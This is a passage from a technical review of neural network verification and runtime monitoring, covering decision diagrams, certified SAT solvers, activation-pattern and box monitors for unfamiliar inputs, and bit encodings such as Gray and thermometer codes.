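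Brassart and Simon (2025), in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, measured what real-valued weights cost for a whole network. They call their networks binarized because the inputs and activations are bits, but the weights are floating-point numbers. They compiled networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output, over all possible inputs:

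| Inputs | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (seconds) | 0.018 | 0.18 | 3.54 | 102.5 | 2,693 |

Between 20 and 25 inputs, the time rose by a factor of 26, or 1.9 for each additional input. With 15 inputs, going from 5 to 25 hidden neurons also raised the average time, from 0.8 to 957 seconds.

The second result is partly due to the method. A network with 15 binary inputs has only 32,768 possible input combinations, and a computer can evaluate them all in a fraction of a second and build the diagram from the outputs. The compiler instead builds a diagram for every neuron and substitutes them into one another, which produces large intermediate diagrams. Evaluating every combination would avoid this, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional input bit.

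### Small compiled networks beside a large one

Brassart and Simon therefore propose compiling only part of a system. They place a few small networks, called approximators, beside a large one. For a yes-or-no question, the system returns the maximum of all the networks' outputs, so the result is yes if any approximator outputs yes. Otherwise, the result is the large network's output.

This allows some properties to carry over from an approximator to the system. Suppose a diagram proves that an approximator's output never depends on a person's gender. If the approximator outputs yes for one person, it also outputs yes for an otherwise identical person of another gender, so the system accepts both. This guarantee does not cover people whom only the large network accepts.

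The abstract says that the method can analyse over 94% of decisions in standard benchmarks. The figure comes from one dataset, Adult, and concerns only positive decisions. With one approximator, the system recognized 88% of the cases whose correct answer was yes, and the approximator alone recognized 83%, a ratio of 94%. The ratio was 87% for Diabetes, 80% for Titanic and 75% for Compas. Using three approximators raised the ratio to between 87% and 97%. The method covers no negative decisions, because the system outputs one only if the large network does too.

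Decisions that the diagram covers can also be wrong, because the large network cannot correct an approximator that wrongly outputs yes. Brassart and Simon report a 26% rate of these errors on Adult. They increase the penalty for false positives in training, but a heavy penalty makes the approximators output no for almost every input. The combined system's F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was up to three points below that of an ordinary neural network.

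It is also unclear whether a diagram could have represented the 94% of decisions. Adult has 113 binary inputs after conversion, and Brassart and Simon don't report the approximators' size or compile time. If the compile times above kept growing at the same rate, a network with ten hidden neurons and 113 inputs would take more than 10^28 seconds to compile. For compilation to be feasible, the approximators would have to be much simpler than that network or use only a few of the inputs.

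### Solvers and certified answers

Most work on verifying binarized networks uses SAT solvers instead of decision diagrams. The solver searches a given region of inputs for one that the network assigns to a different class. If none exists, the network is robust in that region. Older tools translate every neuron into many small logical clauses, which can add up to millions. Jia and Rinard (2020) avoided this in their solver MiniSatCS by keeping each neuron as a single counting condition.

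A solver can use such a condition to infer values. For example, suppose a neuron is on exactly when at least 2 of the literals x1, x2 and not x3 are true. If the solver has set x1 and x2 to 1, the neuron must be on, whatever x3 is. If the solver assumes that the neuron is off and has set x1 to 1, the other two literals must be false, so x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. For each neuron, the solver only needs to keep count of the true literals and the undecided ones.

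Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built this into a newer solver and made its answers checkable. When the solver finds no adversarial input, it writes a proof, and a separate, formally verified program checks every step. This matters because tools in the annual competitions for neural network verification have repeatedly given wrong answers. While developing the checker, the researchers found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing had not revealed.

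They tested the solver on 960 questions about robustness. In 125 cases there was no adversarial input. The solver proved this for all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit. The best earlier combination of solver and checker managed 77. Without proofs, the new solver answered each of the 960 questions in at most 75 seconds. In the other 835 cases an adversarial input existed, which supports the argument that a yes-or-no answer is often not informative enough.

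For counting, Yang and colleagues extended an approximate counter. It adds random conditions, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If n solutions remain after m conditions, the estimate is n × 2^m. The method produced certified counts for 827 of the 960 questions, compared with 41 for its predecessor. On the questions that both could certify, it was 218 times as fast. The certificate confirms that the program carried out the steps correctly, but the random conditions can still produce a poor estimate. As in the NPAQ tests, the estimate has up to a 20% chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.8.

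Diagrams give exact counts, but BDD4BNN does not provide a certificate, and results reported from an exact method can still be wrong. For one network in the 2021 comparison, the reported average share of adversarial inputs within distance 4 is 97%. This is impossible given the safe distances in the same paper, which imply that the share was at most 3% for four of the ten images. A checkable certificate would help show whether such an error is in the computation or only in the table.

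Yang and colleagues did not test BDD4BNN, so nobody has yet compared the newest solvers with diagrams directly. Their counter is faster than the kind of counter that NPAQ uses. Even without certificates, it finished 868 of the 960 questions within the time limit, against 770 for a current version of the older approach. The lead of 5 to 1,340 times is therefore probably smaller today. The better choice depends on the question:

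| Question | Better suited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any adversarial input in the region? | solver | it can stop at the first one and need not describe the rest |
| Can someone else check the answer? | certified solver | it supplies a proof that a separate program can verify |
| Roughly how many are there, in a wide network or a large region? | approximate counter | it does not have to store the whole set |
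| Exactly how many are there, and in which classes? | diagram | each count takes seconds once the diagrams exist |
| Which inputs fix the decision? | diagram | BDD packages can compute minimal sets directly |

Building a decision diagram takes much longer than querying it, while a solver formula is quick to write but slow to solve. A solver is usually the better first choice for a single question about a region. A diagram becomes worthwhile when there are many questions about the same region, provided it fits in memory.

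## Monitoring and verification without decision diagrams

In operation, a monitor only has to check whether a new pattern is in the stored set or close to a pattern in it. Decision diagrams support many more operations, so simpler data structures may be enough.

### Lists and hash tables

A 40-bit pattern takes five bytes, so the patterns of all 60,000 MNIST training images fit in a 300-kilobyte list. A hash table can check whether a pattern is among them in a step or two. A decision diagram of the same patterns may well take more memory. Each node stores the index of a bit and references to two successors, which takes about 32 bytes in a typical package. The diagram is therefore smaller than the list only if it has fewer than 9,375 nodes, and the general upper bound, one node per recorded bit, is 2.4 million.

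A program can also compute Hamming distances from a list without enlarging the set of stored patterns. It XORs the new pattern with each stored one and counts the 1s, which mark the bits that differ. This takes a few processor instructions for 40 bits, so comparing one new pattern with all 60,000 should take roughly a tenth of a millisecond. The smallest count is the distance to the nearest recorded pattern, whereas an enlarged diagram only shows whether the new pattern is within a radius chosen in advance. The distance is useful because the MNIST network's error rate rose with it in the 2019 experiments.

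Scanning a list takes longer as the list grows, while a lookup in a diagram never needs more than one test per bit. The difference could matter with tens of millions of recorded patterns. Apart from lookup speed, the advantage of a diagram is in operations on whole sets. No practical list could hold the 1.2 billion patterns within distance 10 of a single pattern, and a list offers no direct way to find the corners of a box that are farthest from all the data. Developers may need such operations before the network goes into service, but monitoring it afterwards doesn't require them.

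### Arrays of patterns for convolutional networks

Olber, Radlak and colleagues built a monitor on this principle in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2022). They considered the 2019 monitor too inefficient for any modern architecture. Modern image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which apply each filter at every position in the image to produce a grid of numbers called a channel. In one of the paper's examples, a layer outputs 512 channels of 28 × 28 numbers, or 401,408 activations per image.

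To keep the patterns short, Olber and colleagues reduce each channel to its largest value, which leaves 512 numbers. Averages worked less well. A channel's bit is 1 if its value exceeds a threshold set at a chosen percentile. They describe this percentile in two ways, first over the values from the same image and then over a dataset. The first version would give every pattern in a layer the same number of 1s, apart from ties. The Hamming distance between any two patterns would then be even, because each channel that was 1 only in the first pattern would be matched by a channel that was 1 only in the second.

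For a new image, the monitor finds the distance to the nearest training pattern in each of several layers. It issues a warning if the distance is above the layer's threshold in a majority of these layers. A graphics processor compares the new pattern with all the stored ones in parallel. For very large training sets, the researchers suggest a ball tree, which groups similar patterns so that a search can skip most of them. The conference slides by Olber and colleagues describe a separate structure for each layer and class.

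The evaluation framework covers 17 methods, two network architectures and seven image datasets, and Olber and colleagues report that their monitor outperformed the state of the art. No single layer was best for every network, so they chose the layers, percentiles and thresholds using a validation set that included unfamiliar images. The 2019 monitor needed no such examples. A threshold tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image may not suit another, which is one reason Olber and colleagues prefer settings with a low threshold.

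### One box, two boxes and patterns

The alternative to patterns is to keep the real-valued activations and enclose them in boxes. Henzinger and colleagues divide the activation vectors of each class into clusters and build a box around each cluster. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) illustrates the effect of clustering with two neurons and five training vectors: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2).

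A single box around the five vectors runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. The first three vectors and the last two form separate clusters. The box around the first cluster runs from 0.1 to 0.2 for the first neuron and from 0.5 to 1.0 for the second. The box around the second cluster runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and from 0.2 to 0.3. A pattern monitor with a threshold of 0.4 for both neurons would record the patterns 01 and 10.

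| New vector | One box | Two boxes | Patterns 01 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.7) | accepts | accept | accept |
| (0.8, 0.8) | accepts | reject | reject |
| (0.3, 0.9) | accepts | reject | accept |
| (3, 0.25) | rejects | reject | accept |

In the second row, both neurons have high values at once, which never happened in training. The single box accepts the vector because it limits each neuron separately. The last two rows show that one-bit patterns cannot distinguish 0.3 from 0.1 or 3 from 1. If the threshold were 0, as is usual, every vector in the example would have the pattern 11, so the pattern monitor would accept all four new ones.

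Wu and colleagues measure how much of the single box the smaller boxes take up. They divide the single box into equal cells, with as many intervals per neuron as there are training vectors, and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In the example, they touch 7 of 25 cells, a coverage of 0.28. This overstates the true share of the area, 12.5%, because a whole cell is counted even if a box touches just a corner. The measure is still useful for comparing different numbers of clusters, and it avoids calculating tiny volumes in many dimensions.

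### How well box monitors work

Henzinger and colleagues build their monitor from the correctly classified training images, as in the 2019 monitor. They add clusters until one more would hardly make the clusters tighter. In operation, the monitor warns if no box of the predicted class contains the new activation vector. When it watches several layers, it accepts an image only if the vector from each layer lies in one of that layer's boxes for the predicted class. A box needs two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of training images, and it doesn't depend on ReLU, unlike on/off patterns at a threshold of zero.

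Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the rest as unfamiliar. With five familiar and five unfamiliar digits, enlarging each box by 9% removed all false warnings on the test images. Monitoring several layers helped most when the network was trained on only a few classes. Traffic signs were harder because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, and the monitor needed coarser clusters and boxes enlarged by 10%. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add bounds on the combined values of each pair of neurons. Boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

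Wu and colleagues added a second set of boxes around the activation vectors of training images that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts an activation vector that lies only in a box of correct examples, returns "uncertain" for one that lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects all others. Many uncertain verdicts suggest either that the boxes are too large or that the network does not separate its classes well.

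Wu and colleagues tested 480 such monitors on a digit classifier, using 10,000 handwritten digits as familiar images and 10,000 pictures of clothing as unfamiliar ones. With few clusters, the monitors rarely rejected a digit but missed many pictures of clothing. More clusters greatly reduced the misses, and the number of correctly accepted digits fell only at the finest settings. In most cases, uncertain verdicts either never occurred or disappeared when the clusters were fine. They point out that the lack of uncertain verdicts may not mean much, since a cluster can shrink until it contains a single image.

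They also found that choosing the clustering setting separately for each class always gave a better F1 score than using one setting for all classes. If they chose the settings on the same images used for scoring, separate settings could hardly have scored lower, because the options included using the same setting for every class. Digits and clothing are also easy to tell apart. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues cite their own use of this pair as a counterexample to principled data collection.

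### Do diagrams only suit small layers?

Henzinger and colleagues argue that decision diagrams are practical only for layers with few neurons. They cite the rebuilt 2019 monitor, which took 48 seconds to construct, compared with 8 seconds for the box monitor, and ran out of memory at 84 neurons. However, the 8 seconds cover only drawing the boxes. Clustering the activation vectors took another 159 seconds on average, so the box monitor took longer to build in total, though it covered four layers and the diagram covered one.

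The memory failure is stronger evidence, but recording the patterns cannot have caused it. Even if 60,000 patterns of 84 bits shared no nodes, their diagram would have about 5 million nodes and take up 160 megabytes at 32 bytes per node, well under the monitor's 8 gigabytes. The cause must have been enlarging the pattern set by Hamming distance, temporary results that the program did not discard, or the implementation.

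The objection is therefore plausible for enlarged diagrams of wide layers, but it does not apply to binary patterns in general. A list of the same 60,000 patterns takes 630 kilobytes and works for any radius. Even for 512-bit patterns, as in the convolutional example, the list needs less than 4 megabytes, while the bound for the diagram rises to about 1 gigabyte. A monitor for a wide layer can therefore store on/off patterns in a list instead of a diagram.

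### From verdicts to scores

Newer box monitors produce a score instead of a yes-or-no result. Yahiaoui and colleagues, for example, count the violated ranges in each box of the predicted class and use the lowest count as the score. A second version adds up how far the values are outside their ranges. For ordinary ReLU layers, the method clusters training images by activation pattern, merging groups only if even their most different members have similar patterns. It then builds a box around the real-valued activations of each group. For convolutional layers, it replaces each channel's bits with the fraction of positions at which the channel is on.

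The number of clusters in a class is the square root of its number of training images. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 5,000 training images per class, so the monitor has about 70 boxes per class. Yahiaoui and colleagues compared these boxes with a nearest-neighbour method, which stores the training vectors and is the real-valued counterpart of a list of patterns. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. "Far" images come from clearly different collections and "near" images from similar ones.

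| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Network's own confidence | Nearest neighbours | Boxes, predicted class | Boxes, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 93.2 | 91.5 | 94.8 |
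| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.2 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 95.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.0 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 78.6 |

The last column averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the probability that the network gives each class. This version beats nearest neighbours everywhere except on near images for CIFAR-100, so replacing the training vectors with boxes seems to lose little. But for near images it is at most 2.7 points better than the network's confidence, which requires no monitor, and on CIFAR-100 it is slightly worse. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations, did better than the boxes on both kinds of image.

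Another weakness of boxes is that one unusual training image can stretch a range. To address this, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, fit a normal distribution for each neuron in a cluster and keep the interval that should contain about 95% of the values. The monitor then has to tolerate some violations, because if 84 neurons varied independently, only about 1% of familiar images would have every value inside its interval.

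The experiments tested whether the monitors caught the network's mistakes on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Adding clusters to the intervals improved detection on CIFAR-10 but made little difference on traffic signs. Monitoring only the most influential neurons did not reduce performance drastically.

None of the main comparisons by Yahiaoui and colleagues includes a monitor based on binary patterns, so the 2019 test by Henzinger and colleagues still seems to be the most direct comparison between decision diagrams and boxes.

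### Searching over on/off states

A box also limits the on/off states that verification must consider. If a neuron's range before ReLU is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron has the same state for every input in the box. Only neurons whose range crosses zero can be in either state. Yahiaoui and colleagues show that with k such neurons, the accepted inputs form at most 2^k convex pieces. This result holds for fully connected networks when the box covers every hidden neuron and the monitor does not rescale the values. The network is affine within each piece, so linear programming can answer questions about the network there.

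Verifiers for ReLU networks search over the neurons' on/off states because fixing the states of all N neurons makes the network affine. There are up to 2^N combinations, so verifiers use branch and bound. They fix one neuron at a time, calculate what this implies for the others, and abandon a branch once they can show it contains no violation.

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give an example with two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The network has two ReLU neurons and the output

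y = −ReLU(2x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose an output of −0.5 or lower would be dangerous. If the verifier starts by assuming that the first neuron is off, x1 is at most 0. Then x1 − x2 is also at most 0, so the second neuron is off, y is 0, and the whole branch is safe. In the other branch, the input (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6, so the network can produce a dangerous output. Starting with the second neuron is less helpful because, if it is off, x1 is at most x2, but the first neuron could still be on or off.

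The order in which a verifier branches on neurons affects the size of the search, much as the variable order affects the size of a decision diagram. But a verifier can choose a different next neuron in each branch, while a diagram must test its bits in the same order on every path. Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose the next neuron using earlier searches. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it reduced the average verification time by 6% to 56% compared with the standard rules.

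### Reusing impossible combinations

Engineers often run many similar searches on one network, for instance testing one radius after another to find the largest safe perturbation of an image. A verifier normally starts each search from scratch, even if earlier searches ruled out most of the combinations. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record the combinations that a search rules out, which they call conflicts, and reuse them in later searches.

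In the two-neuron example, "the first neuron is off" is a conflict, because no input with this state gives an output of −0.5 or lower. It remains a conflict if the limit changes to −0.8 or the range of inputs shrinks, because any input that gives a dangerous output in the new search would also have done so in the old one. If the limit changes to 0, the conflict no longer holds, because y is 0 when both neurons are off, and that output now counts as dangerous. In general, a later search can reuse a conflict if the network is the same, the new input region lies within the old one, and every output that counts as dangerous now also did before.

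In a larger network, a conflict might be "neuron 3 on, neuron 8 off, neuron 12 on". The verifier stores it as a logical clause that requires at least one of the three states to be different. At each step, it passes the states fixed so far to a SAT solver. If they contradict a clause, the verifier abandons the branch. If neuron 3 is on and neuron 8 is off, the solver infers that neuron 12 must be off, and the verifier adds this to its linear constraints.

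The condition about regions matters in the search for the largest safe radius. If the verifier tests radius 8, then 4, then 6, the third search can use the conflicts from radius 8 but not those from radius 4. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to the verifier Marabou and compared it with the original version:

| Task | Cases | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Solved without reuse | Solved with reuse |
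|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe radius for digits | 1,000 | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 | 185 |
| Spacecraft docking, splitting the input region | 491 | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 | 491 |

These are speed-ups of 1.35 and 1.92 times. For the digits, the verifier recorded 107 conflicts per image on average, but it used inherited conflicts to abandon a branch or fix a state only about eight times. A few well-placed conflicts can save time because each may remove a large part of the search. In a third test, the verifier looked for small sets of pixels that guarantee the classification of a traffic sign. Reusing conflicts could help with only 70 of 1,000 images because the other searches produced no conflicts. The average set shrank from 849 to 844 pixels.

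### Why not store all possible patterns?

The recorded conflicts cover only some of the impossible combinations, and many are impossible only for a particular query. A decision diagram of all the patterns that a network can produce would be more general. BDD4BNN can compute this set of patterns for binarized networks within a region, because the inputs are bits and Boolean operations are enough.

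Boolean operations are not enough when inputs are real-valued. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron cannot be off while the second is on, because x2 is never negative, but a diagram of on/off states does not contain that fact. A program would have to find such impossible combinations by solving linear inequalities and then record them in the diagram.

The number of checks is the obstacle, even if the finished diagram would be small. For a layer of 40 neurons, testing every pattern at a rate of a thousand per second would take about 35 years. A search that eliminates groups of patterns at once could be much faster, but it would still have to cover every possible pattern. A verifier checking a specific property can stop at the first violation, or discard any branch that is clearly safe without determining which patterns occur there.

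### Partial patterns as specifications

A verifier can assume one activation pattern and prove a property of every input that matches it, instead of listing all possible patterns. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* proposes this as an alternative to the usual robustness proofs, which cover small perturbations of known images. These perturbations are much smaller than the differences between real images. In one example, a test image of a "1" differed from the closest training image by up to 0.53 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing that training image's pixels by at most 0.2 made the network answer "8", so a robustness proof covering every image within 0.53 of it would fail.

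The method finds neurons that are either on for nearly all training images of a class or off for nearly all of them. Its one setting, δ, is between 0.5 and 1. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least a share δ of the images, and off if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ. All other neurons are free. In an example with six neurons, the ten training points of one class produce the pattern 100101 eight times and 110101 twice. With δ = 1, the result is 1–0101, where the dash marks the free neuron.

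The second class produces 110010 seven times, 010010 twice and 110011 once. With δ = 1, the pattern is –1001–. (The published table has the fourth and fifth states swapped.) With δ = 0.8, the pattern is 110010, which only seven of the ten points match. The method applies δ to each neuron separately, so the share of points that match the whole pattern can be lower than δ.

On MNIST, the same effect is larger because the network has about a thousand hidden neurons. The following totals come from adding up the published counts for the ten digits:

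| δ | Test images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the researchers used Marabou to prove that the network classifies every possible image matching the pattern as a 1. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The abstract gives this 84% as a result for MNIST, but it is the highest share for any digit. For δ = 0.99, the researchers also proved that no image can match the patterns of two different digits. With δ = 1, they could construct images that match the patterns of any two digits.

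A monitor can check the pattern while the network is running with one comparison per fixed neuron, and the proof guarantees that the network classifies every matching input as a "1". The proof does not show that this classification is correct, since images of random noise may also match the pattern.

Researchers have also combined a pattern with a limit on the perturbation. They took seven digit images for which a perturbation of at most 0.05 can change the network's answer. When they considered only perturbed images that match the pattern for δ = 0.99, they proved robustness for all seven at 0.05 and for six at 0.3. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they proved robustness against one particular wrong class for three of seven images, at a perturbation of 0.12 with δ = 0.9. These claims are narrower than ordinary robustness because the pattern excludes the known counterexamples. On MNIST,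 patterns with δ = 0.9 match fewer than one test image in twelve.

### Proofs that depend on a monitor

A box can serve as an assumption too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues developed their box monitor for this purpose, in the work on direct perception that also introduced difference bounds. Verifying a whole camera network is difficult because it has too many inputs and layers. Nobody can state formally which combinations of pixels count as a road, either. The method therefore leaves out the pixels and the early layers. As Cheng and colleagues describe it in their tutorial, the verifier answers the following question about the layers after the monitored one:

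Is there a vector v, with m_i ≤ v_i ≤ M_i for every monitored neuron i, that the later layers turn into a dangerous output?

Here m_i and M_i are the smallest and largest activations in the training data, with a small margin added. If no such vector exists, the network cannot produce a dangerous output as long as all the activations stay in the box. In operation, the monitor checks whether they do. When it warns, the proof no longer applies, and the vehicle needs some other safe response.

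The five training vectors from the earlier example show how the shape of the assumption can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the network's output is the sum of the two activations, and an output above 1.5 is dangerous. The largest sum in the training data is 1.3, but in the single box both activations can be 1.0, so the sum can reach 2.0 and the proof fails. With two boxes, the largest sums are 1.2 and 1.3, and the verifier can prove each box safe separately. Adding a margin of 0.05 to every bound would raise the larger sum to 1.4, which is still safe.

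The patterns 01 and 10 would not be enough for this proof. They also exclude the vector (1.0, 1.0), but the pattern 10 allows any value above 0.4 for the first neuron, so the sum has no upper limit. The proof for the digit 1 avoids this problem because it includes the early layers, where the limited range of the pixels limits every activation. A proof that starts in the middle of the network needs bounds in addition to the patterns, such as those of a box.

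## How resolution affects the size and usefulness of the diagram

More bits per neuron can provide such bounds, because every interval between two thresholds has a lower and an upper end. They also distinguish weak activations from strong ones. However, the diagram grows, although far more slowly than the number of cells, and familiar inputs fall outside the stored set more often.

### Many more cells, somewhat more nodes

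With d neurons and b bits per neuron, a diagram has db variables and distinguishes 2^(db) cells. Each recorded pattern adds at most one decision node per bit, so N patterns need at most Ndb decision nodes. The table shows this for 40 neurons and 60,000 patterns, one for each MNIST training image.

| Bits per neuron | Intervals | Variables | Cells | Upper bound on decision nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
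| 1 | 2 | 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.4 million |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.8 million |
| 3 | 8 | 120 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 7.2 million |

Going from one bit to two multiplies the number of cells by about a trillion but only doubles the bound on the diagram's size.

Doubling the number of bits can more than double the actual size of the diagram. Patterns share nodes mostly near the root, where there are few possible beginnings (1,024 for the first ten bits), and near the terminals, where there are few possible endings. Nearly all the additional bits fall in the middle, where unrelated patterns each need their own nodes. For 60,000 random patterns, the expected size is about 570,000 decision nodes at 40 bits and about 3 million at 80. Real patterns are less random, so both diagrams should be smaller.

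Coverage is a bigger problem than size. However fine the cells are, 60,000 images can occupy at most 60,000 of them. Suppose that ten of the 40 neurons vary within a class, each independently on for half of the images, while the other thirty never change. One bit per neuron then gives 1,024 patterns. The class's 6,000 training images would produce nearly all of them, and only 0.3% of new images would fall in a cell with no training images. If a second bit divides each of these ten neurons' values into four equally likely intervals, there are 1,048,576 cells. The diagram would still have at most 480,000 nodes, but the monitor would warn about 99.4% of new images because they would fall in cells with no training images.

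Correlation between real neurons weakens the effect. But if developers keep the old thresholds and add new ones, every image in a visited fine cell is also in a visited coarse cell, so warnings can only become more frequent, on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The one-bit monitor of Cheng and colleagues already warned on about a third of the traffic signs before enlargement. Nobody seems to have published figures for two bits on the same networks.

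Developers can use the training data to estimate the share of new images that will fall in unvisited cells. By the Good-Turing rule from statistics, it is roughly the share of training images that are alone in their cells. For a monitor, this estimate is probably too low, because the network has adapted to the training images.

The position of the thresholds matters as much as their number. If they are set so that the two-bit monitor works like a minimum-maximum monitor, its diagram is a single chain of 80 nodes. Thresholds at the quartiles of each neuron's activations tend instead to spread the images over many cells.

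### How many variables are practical

Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 variables but report no measurement. A monitor within this limit could cover 200 neurons with one bit each, 100 with two or 66 with three. For wider layers, they propose monitoring only selected neurons, so a developer with a fixed number of variables has to choose between covering more neurons and using finer intervals.

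Later evidence on the limit to the number of variables is mixed. The rebuilt monitor of Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory at 84 variables, but Zhang and colleagues built diagrams over 784 input bits for binarized networks. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues gives no newer limit.

These results are compatible because the number of variables does not determine a diagram's size. A counting condition on 784 bits has a regular diagram of moderate size, while an irregular set over far fewer bits can need a huge one. Only recording patterns remains practical well beyond 200 bits, so the 200-bit figure is best read as a rule of thumb for monitors that also enlarge and reorder their diagrams.

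Enlarging the stored set of patterns and reordering the variables both take longer when there are more bits. Each enlargement step has to free every bit once. The usual reordering method, sifting, moves one bit at a time through all positions by swapping it with its neighbours, then leaves it where the diagram was smallest. For n bits, this takes on the order of n² swaps. Going from 40 bits to 280 therefore takes about 49 times as many swaps, each on a diagram that is probably larger.

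### Binary, Gray and thermometer codes

A monitor with several bits per neuron needs a code that assigns a bit string to each interval. The choice affects both the size of the diagram and the meaning of Hamming distance. These are three codes for eight intervals, numbered from the lowest activations to the highest:

| Interval | Ordinary binary | Gray | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 | 0000000 |
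| 1 | 001 | 001 | 0000001 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 | 0000011 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 | 0000111 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 0001111 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 | 0011111 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 | 0111111 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 | 1111111 |

If the perturbation bounds for a neuron overlap the middle two intervals, 3 and 4, the monitor has to accept both. In ordinary binary, their codes are 011 and 100, which differ in every bit. The diagram needs five nodes, one for the first bit and two each for the second and third, because the values it can accept there depend on the first bit. In Gray code, the intervals are 010 and 110. The first bit can take either value, so the diagram needs only two nodes, which check that the second bit is 1 and the third is 0.

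Neighbouring intervals in Gray code differ in exactly one bit, so one test can cover any two neighbours by ignoring that bit. Eight intervals form 36 unbroken ranges, from single intervals to all eight. Gray code needs fewer nodes than ordinary binary for five of these ranges and the same number for the other 31. For intervals 1 to 6, for example, it needs two nodes instead of five.

Cheng used ordinary binary codes for the two-bit monitor. With the Gray codes 00, 01, 11 and 10, a range covering the middle two intervals would need one node instead of three, and no range would need more than two. The diagram for one training image and 40 neurons would then have at most 80 nodes instead of 120.

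Gray code has this advantage only for ranges of neighbouring intervals. The set of intervals 0, 1, 4 and 5 needs three nodes in Gray code but only one in ordinary binary, where testing the second bit is enough. If each neuron has one exact interval, both codes need one node per bit.

Another option is one-hot code, which uses a separate bit for every interval and sets exactly one to 1. *Interactive Cost Configuration Over Decision Diagrams* (2014), a paper on software that helps customers configure products, cites experiments in which ordinary binary gave smaller diagrams than one-hot code. One-hot code also doesn't capture how close two intervals are, since the codes for any two different intervals are at Hamming distance 2.

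### Codes that preserve distance

Hamming distance was already a poor measure of closeness for the two-bit monitor's codes, and it can be worse for longer binary codes. *Beyond the Hamming Cliff* (Davies, Aitsam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 127 and 128, which differ in all eight bits of ordinary binary. Such extreme jumps are rare, and neighbouring numbers in a long binary code differ in about two bits on average, according to *Encoding Numerical Data for Generative Quantum Machine Learning* (2026).

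Gray code removes these jumps, but Hamming distance is still unreliable. With eight intervals, the codes for the lowest and highest, 000 and 100, differ in only one bit, so a monitor with radius 1 would accept a neuron that goes from its lowest interval to its highest.

A thermometer code, like the one in the search for empty corners, solves both problems, because its Hamming distance counts the thresholds between two activations. It has one bit per threshold, so a neuron with k intervals needs k − 1 bits, compared with log₂ k in binary or Gray code:

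| Intervals | Bits per neuron, binary or Gray | Bits per neuron, thermometer | Variables for 40 neurons, binary or Gray | Variables for 40 neurons, thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 80 | 120 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 120 | 280 |
| 16 | 4 | 15 | 160 | 600 |

With eight intervals, the four extra bits per neuron already take a 40-neuron monitor past the 200 variables that Cheng and colleagues considered practical.

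More variables do not always mean more nodes. Only eight of the 128 seven-bit strings are valid thermometer codes. *Bisimilar Conversion of Multi-valued Networks to Boolean Networks* (2020) notes that a code of this kind leaves some strings unused whenever there are more than two levels. No activation can produce an unused string, so the diagram may give either answer for it. This freedom lets the diagram represent any range of intervals with at most two nodes per neuron, one to check the lower end and one to check the upper end. The diagram for one training image would have at most 80 nodes for 40 neurons, although it has 280 variables. With many images, this saving may shrink because the diagram has to distinguish their combinations.

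The complement of a stored set contains every unused string, so counting the strings in it would greatly overstate the number of patterns. Lindvall Bulancea, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings*, warn about this in their own setting and intersect the complement with the set of valid codes. For a thermometer code with eight intervals, the diagram of valid codes takes only 12 nodes per neuron.

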